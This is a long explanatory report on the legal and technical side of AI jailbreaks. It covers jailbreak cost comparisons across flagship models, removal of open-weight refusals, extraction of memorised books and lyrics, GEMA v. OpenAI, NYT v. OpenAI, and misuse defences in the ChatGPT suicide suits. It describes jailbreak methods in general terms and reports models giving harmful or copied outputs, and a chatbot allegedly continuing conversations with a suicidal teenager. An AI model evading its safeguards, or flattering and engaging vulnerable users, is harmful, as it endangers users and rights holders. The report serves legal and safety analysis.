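Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own test. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies in June and July 2026. They assembled 1,000 combinations of their building blocks at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The test set was 360 harmful requests about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. To save money, they tried each combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only for the combinations that did well. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one subject.

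| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The formula for repeated attempts fits this experiment better than it fits most real attacks, because the first set of combinations was random. The success rate against Grok 4.5 was 63 in 1,000, so an attacker drawing combinations at random would have a better than even chance of finding a universal jailbreak within 11 draws. Reaching the same odds against Gemini 3.1 Pro would take 39 draws. The cost for the two stronger models is a statistical lower limit, because the testers found no universal jailbreak for either.

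The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. An automated judge decided whether each attack had worked, and a human check of 600 decisions found that it had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks but reported only 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. The counts of zero call for more caution, because the study excluded automated searches that adapt to a model's replies, which are the most likely way to break a strong defence. FAR.AI had also helped to test versions of Anthropic's filters before it ranked Anthropic's model, though OpenAI's model did equally well.

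### Skilled attackers and ordinary users

Skill made a large difference in the FAR.AI tests. About 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's combinations, which the expert had not tailored to any particular model. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expects a novice to need far longer than the 7 hours its own experts took.

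Ordinary users can pick up some of that skill. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a simple web search. Exact copies of popular prompts are less reliable because developers tend to block them, so Timm and colleagues adapted what they found. A user who understands why an old, well-known jailbreak worked may succeed even though pasting in the original would often get a refusal.

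None of these tests measures how often ordinary users succeed. That would require a sample of real conversations and a way to tell which users were trying to get past a safeguard, which is difficult for the same reasons that intent is hard to prove in court. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also overstates the work behind many injuries. An attacker building a weapon may need reliable answers to dozens of questions, but a user in crisis can come to harm after one bad answer, which a narrow jailbreak or simply repeating the request can produce.

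The strongest safeguard results concern weapons and hacking, while many of the lawsuits concern suicide, sexual images or copied text. The UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, partly because developers build some filters for a single subject. It also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer's biology results are evidence about a different safeguard from the one at issue in a self-harm case.

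### Hosted and open-weight models

All the models in the FAR.AI comparison were hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls or supervises. The developer of a hosted model can filter each conversation, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. An open-weight model lacks most of these protections because the developer has published its weights, which lets users run their own copies.

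The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals. A developer that later discovers a weakness cannot fix the copies people already have. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of this year's *International AI Safety Report*, also describes open-weight models as particularly susceptible to circumvention.

Jailbreaking has become routine enough that FAR.AI's researchers used it to prepare their own tests. They needed hundreds of harmful requests and had a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro write most of them. They then used other open-weight models to rate the requests, because hosted commercial models often refused to do so.

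The calculation for repeated attempts hardly applies here. Nobody can ban the user, so *k* has no limit, and once the user has removed the refusals, *p* is close to 1 for anything the model can do. One possible defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to unlock. The institute describes early evidence that this can work without harming the model's useful abilities, but it is unclear how precise the filtering can be.

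Hosted models may also be poorly protected. The institute's experts broke the less well-defended hosted models about as quickly as open-weight ones. Some hosted services also let customers retrain a model or use it without certain filters, which can create weaknesses that the ordinary chatbot does not have.

### Why the cost varies so much

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money a company puts into building, testing and deploying them.

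Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. In Grok 4.5, by contrast, xAI fixed the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that an expert had found in Grok 4.3, but the new model had as many or more in every other subject. FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which other companies already use a defence. It has a reason to call the problem fixable, because it is promoting its own minimum standard, but the two models that resisted all 1,500 combinations support its case.

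No amount of effort has produced a model that nobody can break. Anthropic says full robustness is "probably impossible", and even its heavily tested Fable 5 had two narrow jailbreaks before release. A developer that offers a model to the public can be practically certain that some users will get past its safeguards, but it has much more control over how hard that is. Courts may therefore want to know what a jailbreak costs when they assess the developer's care. In the summer of 2026, the same attack kit could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on one company's flagship model. On two others, it would probably have cost more than $14,000, if the kit found one at all.

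## Extractive prompts and who is responsible for copied text

An extractive prompt is an input written to make a model output text it holds. Sometimes the user has to jailbreak the model first, but some models give the text on request. A developer that blames the user for copied text has to show that the user made the copy, which is difficult if the user only asked a question.

The extracted text may be a memorised work, such as a song or a novel, or personal data, such as a telephone number from a web page in the training data. It may also be the hidden instructions in a system prompt. A model receives those instructions in each conversation, so extracting them does not show what it retained from training. The company that wrote the instructions is usually the one that complains, and it may sue the user. Songwriters and people whose telephone numbers leak, by contrast, took no part in the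 conversation and may never learn of it.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce passages of its training data nearly word for word. Training adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and does not store documents as separate files. A passage that appears on many web pages can still affect the weights enough for the model to reproduce it, so a model is probably more likely to memorise a popular song than an obscure newspaper article.

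Researchers use two main tests for memorisation. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model reproduces it when given the words that precede it in the training data. It is extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that produces it. Tests of discoverable memorisation usually find more, because the tester can prompt the model with the exact text that precedes the passage. They are good evidence of what a model has memorised, while tests of extractable memorisation give a closer estimate of what an outsider could get out of it.

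A single try can miss a passage that would appear on the tenth. Under a probabilistic version of the discoverable test, a passage therefore qualifies if it has at least probability *p* of appearing within *n* tries. The formula for repeated jailbreak attempts applies here too, and fits better because each try is a fresh draw from the same prompt. If *q*, the chance of success on each try, is 0.1 per cent, a tester needs 693 tries for an even chance of seeing the passage and 2,302 tries for a 90 per cent chance. Almost any passage would qualify if *n* were large enough, so a claim that a model has memorised a book means little without *n* and *p*.

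A low *q* can still be strong evidence. For a 50-token passage to have a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing, the model has to give the correct token a probability of about 87 per cent at each step, on average. A model that gave each correct token a 50 per cent chance would produce the passage about once in a quadrillion tries. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open-weight model and multiply them, but with a commercial chatbot they often have to run the prompt thousands of times and count the replies that contain the passage.

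### Extracting whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models. By the researchers' measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could make it produce almost the whole text of that book from the first few words, using a method that involved no randomness.

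Cooper and colleagues conclude that claimants and defendants in copyright cases both oversimplify. The Harry Potter result does not show that the same model has memorised another novelist's book, nor can a developer use results for the typical book to show that its model has memorised none. Establishing whether a model has memorised a particular work requires testing that work on that model.

That study used models whose weights the researchers could inspect. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested commercial models without that access, in two phases. The researchers first gave each model a short phrase from the beginning of a book and instructed it to complete the phrase. If the reply scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the real text, they moved to the second phase and repeatedly asked the model to continue, to try to recover the rest of the book.

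Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers used a jailbreak that tries many versions of a prompt until one works. Extraction sometimes failed even after a promising start. The researchers also chose the settings that recovered the most text from each model, so the experiment shows what a determined tester can obtain but does not rank the models under equal conditions. All four models now have successors.

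A reader could get the next page of Harry Potter from Gemini or Grok without circumventing any safeguard, so Google and xAI could not have blamed a jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI could have, because they had trained their models to refuse. But refusal training does not remove the book from the weights, and a court may treat the text in the weights as a copy in its own right.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

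A German court has done so. GEMA, a society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Munich Regional Court I decided mostly in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025, in case 42 O 14139/24. The official text is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

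Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot for the words of a named song, and then for its chorus or its first and second verses. The chatbot did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. The lawyers sent some requests through customised versions of the chatbot, which they had set up as an "expert in song lyrics" able to reproduce any song correctly and in full.

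OpenAI argued that its models store patterns of language, not particular texts, and that GEMA had provoked the outputs by testing its prompts several times and using the expert role to move the model away from its neutral behavior. Nearly all the outputs also contained invented lines. In any case, OpenAI said, only the user makes a copy, because the user's prompt starts the process and largely determines the result.

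The court found two separate infringements, one in the model and one in its replies. It held that a memorised lyric is a reproduction even though the model stores it as probabilities spread across its weights. European law likewise treats an MP3 file as a copy, although it discards much of the original recording. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail, because it was enough that the lyrics were in the model and that someone could extract them.

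German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. LG München I accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover a copy that remains in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis.

Most important for the circumvention argument, the court found that a copy still counts as one when it is hard to retrieve. It added that this holds even if retrieval takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's weights, though it cited a leading German commentary that disagrees. On the court's view, a better refusal system makes the lyric harder to reach but does not end the infringement in the model. Whether any user jailbroke the chatbot is therefore irrelevant to that part of the claim.

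The Munich court had to decide who had made the copies in the replies. German courts decide this using *Tatherrschaft*, a concept from criminal law that means control over the act. The court held that OpenAI had this control because it had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the architecture. The lawyers' prompts were simple and did not dictate any content. The court held that a user who merely triggers a copy with a prompt is not the one who made it.

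OpenAI compared itself to the operator of an online radio recorder, whose customers count as the makers of their own recordings under German case law. The court rejected the comparison because a recorder does not shape what it records, whereas OpenAI's models largely determined the content of their replies.

The court then wrote that OpenAI had not lost control to the user, "as could be the case" if the user had provoked the output. Developers are likely to quote this reservation. The court did not define provocation. It also did not decide whether provocation would shift control to the user, because GEMA's prompts were too simple to raise the issue. Trying prompts more than once and giving the chatbot an expert role evidently did not count as provocation.

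OpenAI gave the court the only example of a provoked output. It had set a model a puzzle of 13 small tasks with one-word answers, such as multiplying six by six, and told it to join the answers into a sentence. That sentence contained lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that users can provoke outputs this way, but found the puzzle so unlike GEMA's questions that the example supported GEMA's case. The puzzle's writer had chosen almost every word in advance, whereas GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

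GEMA also claimed that OpenAI had infringed a separate right under European law, the right to make the lyrics available to the public. The court agreed, because this right requires only that members of the public can call up the work, whether or not they do, and anyone with an internet connection could put the same questions to the chatbot. This finding would be easier to challenge if users could get the lyrics only through a difficult jailbreak. The court itself remarked that a work that is hard to perceive may not be publicly available, although it is still a reproduction.

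OpenAI's care mattered only to damages and to whether it could pay compensation instead of stopping the infringement. OpenAI said it had many measures to keep its models from repeating training text, but the court judged its care by whether it had checked its right to use the lyrics, a test that a developer with excellent filters could still fail. The court found OpenAI at least negligent. The company had known about memorisation since 2021, when researchers extracted more than 600 passages from GPT-2 and OpenAI confirmed that they came from the training data.

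The court ordered OpenAI to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered the company to disclose its revenue from the infringements and held it liable for damages, in an amount still to be set. It refused a transition period because OpenAI had known of the complaint for over a year and, by its own account, could train a new model in six months. GEMA lost only a smaller claim, that the chatbot had wrongly attributed garbled lyrics to their authors.

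The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich (6 U 3662/25 e). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling covers only the nine lyrics and that related questions are before the European Court of Justice in a Hungarian case, C-250/25. The Munich judges saw no need to refer questions of their own.

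### The New York Times' examples

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contained more than 100 pages of outputs that the newspaper said copied its articles. OpenAI answered within two weeks. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*, reported that the company admitted to a "rare bug" that produces exact quotes, a form of copying usually called regurgitation.

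OpenAI's main reply was to blame the Times's prompts for the copies. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of going to "elaborate lengths to intentionally manipulate prompts" and calls this a clear misuse of its products. The accusation concerns both the quality of the evidence and who is responsible for the copying. If the prompts were unusual, Exhibit J would be a poor guide to what ordinary users receive, but it would not follow that the Times, rather than OpenAI, was the source of the articles.

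OpenAI seems to have made the accusation without knowing exactly what the Times had typed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to order the Times to produce the prompts used for the exhibit.

The accusation did not help OpenAI much early in the case. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes Judge Sidney Stein's view that the examples, together with allegations of widely publicised copying by users, made it plausible that users were infringing. He only had to decide then whether the claim was plausible. The Times has since lost that claim for a different reason, a change in the law on contributory infringement.

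By September 2026 both sides had far more evidence, and OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations each asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives these figures for regurgitation, which are one party's account of the evidence.

| Who tested | What they examined | Result |
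|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies (0.00012%) |
| News organisations' experts | Logged conversations | Between 0.000002% and 0.00011% |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 outputs about 710 random articles | No copies |
| OpenAI's expert | More than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles | 2.3% of the text, on average |
| Experts for three news organisations | More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of articles; under 4.4% of the text of each, on average |

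The figures from the logs support OpenAI's claim that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old news articles. The company also says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had just one conversation a week, OpenAI's own rate would mean about 1,200 verbatim copies of these publishers' articles a week. The longest copies the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words, a small part of most articles. In Munich, however, 15 words of "Männer" were enough for protection, because those lines were original in themselves.

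When the logs were recorded also matters. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it had a filter against regurgitation. If most of the 20 million conversations came after the filter, they mainly show how well it worked and are weak evidence of what the models would have produced without it.

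OpenAI describes its own expert's adversarial prompts as extreme techniques that no ordinary user would think of. The expert used an average of about 500 prompts per article. The low yield, 2.6 per cent of articles, is good evidence that OpenAI's models have not memorised most news articles in full. But that rate would still mean 26,000 in every million articles, and where a prompt did recover a passage, the prompt's oddity does not explain where the passage came from.

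MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports a similar argument in a related case about books. OpenAI says that at most 0.00007 per cent of conversations reproduced text from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for the judge to rule. The main issue is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI argues that training is fair use because it turns articles into a tool with a different purpose and does not give the public access to the copies. Evidence of extraction bears directly on the claim about public access.

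A ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily settle who is responsible for the outputs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair use, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. ChatGPT can do this without having memorised the text or being given an adversarial prompt.

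### Direct and contributory infringement in the United States

American law distinguishes between making a copy and helping someone else make one. To prove direct infringement, a copyright owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts. Syracuse Law Review's *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* describes how Judge Stein allowed a group of authors to proceed with a direct infringement claim over ChatGPT's outputs in October 2025. He found that a reasonable jury could consider some outputs substantially similar to the authors' books, including two based on George R. R. Martin's work.

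When a machine makes the copy automatically, courts also ask whose deliberate act produced it, a requirement known as volitional conduct. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Stein held that a customer who pressed the record button on a cable company's remote video recorder made the copy. A developer can argue that a prompt is like pressing that button. The comparison is weaker for memorised text, because the recorder copied a broadcast the customer had chosen, whereas the model supplies words from the developer's own training data. The Munich court rejected the comparison with radio recorders for a similar reason.

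Under the doctrine of contributory infringement, a company can be liable for copying by its users. The Supreme Court narrowed this doctrine on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers had pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

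IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) reports that a company is no longer contributorily liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it. All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but two did not join the majority's reasoning. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sotomayor would have kept the older test of whether a company materially contributed to the infringement, and she thought other forms of indirect liability remained possible.

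The effect on the news cases was quick. In June the Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August Judge Stein dismissed the news organisations' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users. He barred them from bringing those claims again and refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

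After *Cox*, a developer accused of contributing to its users' infringement hardly needs to argue that they circumvented its safeguards. It is not liable unless it intended the copying, even if its filters are poor and it knows that some users get past them. Most chatbots have many lawful uses, and a company that trains its models to refuse requests for whole articles will usually have good evidence that it did not intend the copying, unlike a company that advertises its chatbot as a way around newspaper subscriptions.

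Blaming the user therefore helps an American developer more than a German one, at least for text copied in the model's replies. If a developer in the United States persuades a court that the user made the copy, the copyright owner can no longer argue instead that the developer is liable for failing to prevent it. The owner could still pursue any claim over copying during training, and could sue the user, who may be hard to find and unable to pay.

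### Three prompts on either side of the line

The Munich distinction between simple and provoked outputs is easiest to apply when a user asks for the words of a named song. The model supplies the lyrics when given only the title, so the developer controls the copy. Asking again after an incomplete answer should not change this, since GEMA's lawyers tested their prompts repeatedly and still won. In the United States, the developer could argue that the user's request was the volitional act, but a chatbot user would have done less to determine the content than someone using a video recorder, who chose from a published schedule.

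Suppose instead that a student types the first half of a page from a novel and asks for the rest. This prompt contains some of the novel's text, and it shows that the student already has at least part of the book. Each party should be responsible for the words it supplied, although a developer could call the prompt provocation, since few people type out half a page to get the other half. If the page has 300 words and the student typed 150, the student copied those and the model supplied the other 150. The Munich court's reasoning about who determined the content supports this view, although the court did not consider a prompt of this kind.

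The third user asks for a chapter, receives a refusal, and then disguises the request until the model complies. This deliberate circumvention gives the developer its strongest claim that control has passed to the user, who knew of the restriction and overcame a measure meant to prevent the copy. Yet the user contributed nothing to the text of the chapter. The user has control if it depends on who decided that a copy should be made, but the developer keeps it if it depends on who determined the content. The Munich court relied on both kinds of fact without having to choose between them, because GEMA's prompts were simple and left the content to the model.

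The appeal court could resolve this by looking at how hard the safeguard was to defeat. If one rewording is enough to get past a refusal, the developer has hardly lost control of its model. Even if the court sided with OpenAI on the reply, the Munich ruling on the copy inside the model would still apply, so OpenAI would need to win on that point too to escape liability altogether.

A provoked output can also prove that the model contains a copy. A jailbreak removes a refusal, but it does not supply the chapter that the model then produces. If the reply matches several hundred words of the book, and neither the prompt nor a web search supplied them, memorisation is the only realistic explanation. OpenAI's puzzle was different because a model that had never encountered either song could have produced the same sentence from the answers to the puzzle's 13 tasks.

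An expert can distinguish the two situations by comparing the prompt with the output and setting aside every word that the user supplied or specified. The expert can then try the same technique on similar pages that the author wrote after the model's training ended. If the model continues the old pages word for word but generates different text for the new ones, it had memorised the old ones, however strange the prompt was.

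## Misuse as a defence when the product is said to be defective

When someone claims that a defective product injured them, the manufacturer can plead misuse, arguing that the harm came from a use it had no reason to expect. This is the nearest equivalent to a developer's argument in a copyright case that the user made the copy. Courts developed the rules on misuse in cases about physical machines. In *Perez v. VAS*, a 2010 California case published by Justia, a rewinding machine crushed a worker's hand between two rollers, and the manufacturer pleaded misuse. Families who link a relative's death to ChatGPT now want courts to apply product law to a chatbot, and OpenAI has also alleged misuse in response.

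### What the manufacturer has to prove

California's rules matter most here because most of the ChatGPT injury cases discussed below are in its courts. CLM's *California Product Liability Resources* reproduces the state's standard jury instruction on misuse, number 1245. Under that instruction, the defendant must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the defendant's possession, and that this was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" to the defendant, so the jury should consider it the sole cause of the harm.

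The second requirement is hard to meet, because a use can be careless, against the instructions and even illegal without being extraordinary. If a ladder has a label telling people not to stand on the top step, its manufacturer can hardly call it extraordinary when somebody stands there.

The claimant has fairly little to show about misuse. According to the notes for judges in Justia's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2003), the claimant must first produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The defendant must then prove that misuse caused it. Foreseeable use includes foreseeable misuse. One of California's two tests for a defective design, in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when "used or misused" in a reasonably foreseeable way. The state's supreme court set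 out the other test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). The claimant shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Misuse that falls short of a complete defence can still reduce the claimant's damages. The notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009) allow a jury to count the misuse towards comparative fault if it was a substantial factor in causing the injury.

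Many other states draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), one of the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant normally has to identify that alternative. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, explains that the official comments extend the manufacturer's responsibility to foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification, so it has to consider them in both design and warnings.

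The Restatement treats misuse as relevant to whether the product was defective, what caused the harm and how much of the blame the claimant bears, not as a separate defence. Under its comments, some conduct is also so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that a seller has no duty to design against it. The reference to cost helps developers because they can concede that they expected an attack and still argue that blocking it would have made the model too expensive or too quick to refuse harmless requests. California's misuse instruction has no equivalent, although a developer there can make much the same argument when defending the benefits of its design.

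California's first requirement also fits chatbots badly. Unlike a ladder manufacturer, the developer of a hosted model still controls the product while someone misuses it. A strict judge could say that such a product never left the developer's possession. A judge would more probably adapt the wording and let the jury consider the developer's continuing control when it decides what was foreseeable.

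Open-weight models fit the wording better. Someone who downloads a model and removes its trained refusals has modified the product after it left the developer's control. But the technique is cheap and well known, so the developer would struggle to prove that the modification was extraordinary.

### A safeguard as evidence of foresight

A developer builds safeguards against misuse it expects. For example, it trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software, then hires testers to disguise those requests as users might. If the developer later claims that a disguised request was not reasonably foreseeable, the injured person can produce the training plan, the test results and the usage policy that explicitly forbids jailbreaking.

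The circumvention argument assumes both that the developer took reasonable care and that it had no reason to expect the attack that succeeded. Thorough records of the attacks it studied support the first premise but can weaken the second. In a negligence case, the evidence of care may outweigh this disadvantage. It is less useful in a strict liability case, because careful work does not excuse a defective product, while the same records help the claimant to prove foresight.

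Failing to test a model would not by itself protect a developer under this rule, because the legal test is what the company could reasonably have foreseen. Wei and colleagues had published their explanation of jailbreaks by 2023, and a company that sells a chatbot to the public cannot plausibly claim never to have heard of jailbreaks. A developer without safeguards would also face a simpler claim, that the product was defective because it had none. Developers may still object that the rule punishes careful companies, since those that never test have no such records for a claimant to find. The rule might also discourage a company from writing down weaknesses that it has found and does not plan to fix.

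A better reply is that a developer can foresee attempts in general without foreseeing a particular method. A safe-maker expects burglars, but may not expect a way of opening the safe that somebody invented last week. If a general expectation of attack were enough to defeat the misuse defence, no maker of a product with a safety feature could use it, since the feature always shows that the maker expected something to go wrong.

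Most disputes will therefore depend on how precisely the court describes the misuse. Any chatbot developer can foresee that users will try to get round the safeguards, but not the exact sequence of 31 messages that one user sends. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require the defendant to have predicted each step. The sensible equivalent for a jailbreak is to ask whether the class of technique was foreseeable, such as the use of a fictional setting, a claim of professional authority or a disguised format. Developers already test for these, so a new variation within a familiar class should not count as extraordinary.

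A developer has a better defence when the user invented a new class of attack. A jury might accept that the misuse was highly extraordinary if the developer could show that no one had described anything similar and that the attack required rare skill. The developer could not make that argument if any web search would have turned up the technique.

Developers also point out, correctly, that no design can stop every jailbreak attempt, but this does not help them prove that the misuse was unforeseeable. A company that says some users will always get past the safeguards has admitted that it expected them to. The point is more useful in an argument about the design itself. If the safeguards were as good as current methods allow, the claimant may be unable to identify a reasonable alternative, and the product may not be defective, in which case the developer wins without needing the misuse defence.

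A claimant may find it hard to specify an alternative design for a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses some words over others. An engineer cannot point to the part of a model that produced a bad answer in the way they could point to a missing guard on a machine. The safeguards around the model are easier to examine, because a claimant can propose a filter, an age check or a rule for ending a conversation, and an expert can test whether it would have blocked the harmful exchange.

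The requirement that misuse be the sole cause also limits the defence. Suppose a user disguises a harmful request in an entirely new way while a faulty update has disabled the filter on the model's answers. Even if the disguise was extraordinary, it was not the sole cause of the harm if a working filter would have blocked the answer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known test of this defence is the case Adam Raine's family filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Fortune (2025) reported the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the 16-year-old's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

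The family also alleges that OpenAI already used technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this is useful evidence of an alternative design, because OpenAI could not say that it lacked the means to block a conversation. But judging whether a teenager is in danger takes context, which makes it harder than comparing an answer with the text of a known song. Cutting off someone in distress may also harm them. A jury weighing the design's risks and benefits would have to decide whether it was safest to end the conversation, alert someone or continue talking.

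OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions, according to Kang's (2025) summary in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. The Decoder reports that the company said he had broken its terms of use, repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, and been referred to support resources more than 100 times. It argued that the family had quoted only selected excerpts from the transcripts, and it gave the court the full versions under seal.

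The company also disputed causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its statement that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the teenager had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. If a jury concluded that he would have died even without ChatGPT, the family's claim over his death would fail whether or not he had misused the product.

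The family and its lawyer, Jay Edelson, dispute OpenAI's account, saying the company released GPT-4o despite concerns about the model's safety and its tendency to flatter users. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer had described the model as "insufficiently aligned" in its interactions with users. These claims shift the argument from the teenager's conduct to the product and what OpenAI knew at release.

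Under California's instruction, OpenAI would have to prove more than deliberate evasion. A teenager who hides the purpose of a question is doing what parents, teachers and the company's own testers would all expect. The breach of the terms of use adds little, since a company that prohibits a use probably foresaw it. Proof that the teenager knowingly and often defeated OpenAI's warnings may support a finding of comparative fault, but it falls far short of showing that his conduct was extraordinary enough to count as the sole cause.

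The 100 referrals could help either side. They support OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked and that the teenager had clear warning. They also suggest that the system recognised the subject more than 100 times, which fits the family's allegation that it detected the danger and carried on. The sealed transcripts should show when the referrals appeared and what the model said next. The referrals would be good evidence for OpenAI if each one ended the discussion, but for the family if further harmful answers followed each one.

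The jury may also hear about safeguards that OpenAI added afterwards. On the day of the suit, the company published a post describing improvements it hoped to make, including changes to how it blocks content. California law normally bars evidence of later repairs offered to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that this bar does not apply to strict liability. The family could therefore use a later safeguard as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

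No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true or whether the misuse defence applies to them.

### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven other cases asked the California courts to put their suits and *Raine* before one judge, a request summarised in the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Five of the eight cases concerned deaths. Those who died were aged between 16 and 48, and only two were minors. Four of those suits also alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

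OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and First County Bank, the claimant in another case, opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, granted coordination of twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and the number JCCP 5431. The judge paused the cases until a coordination judge took over and barred both sides from further challenging the adequacy of the claims during the pause. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective or whether anyone had misused it.

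The proceeding has grown since then. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge on 24 July that the roughly two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. The judge was starting to plan litigation that may last for years. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) said the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

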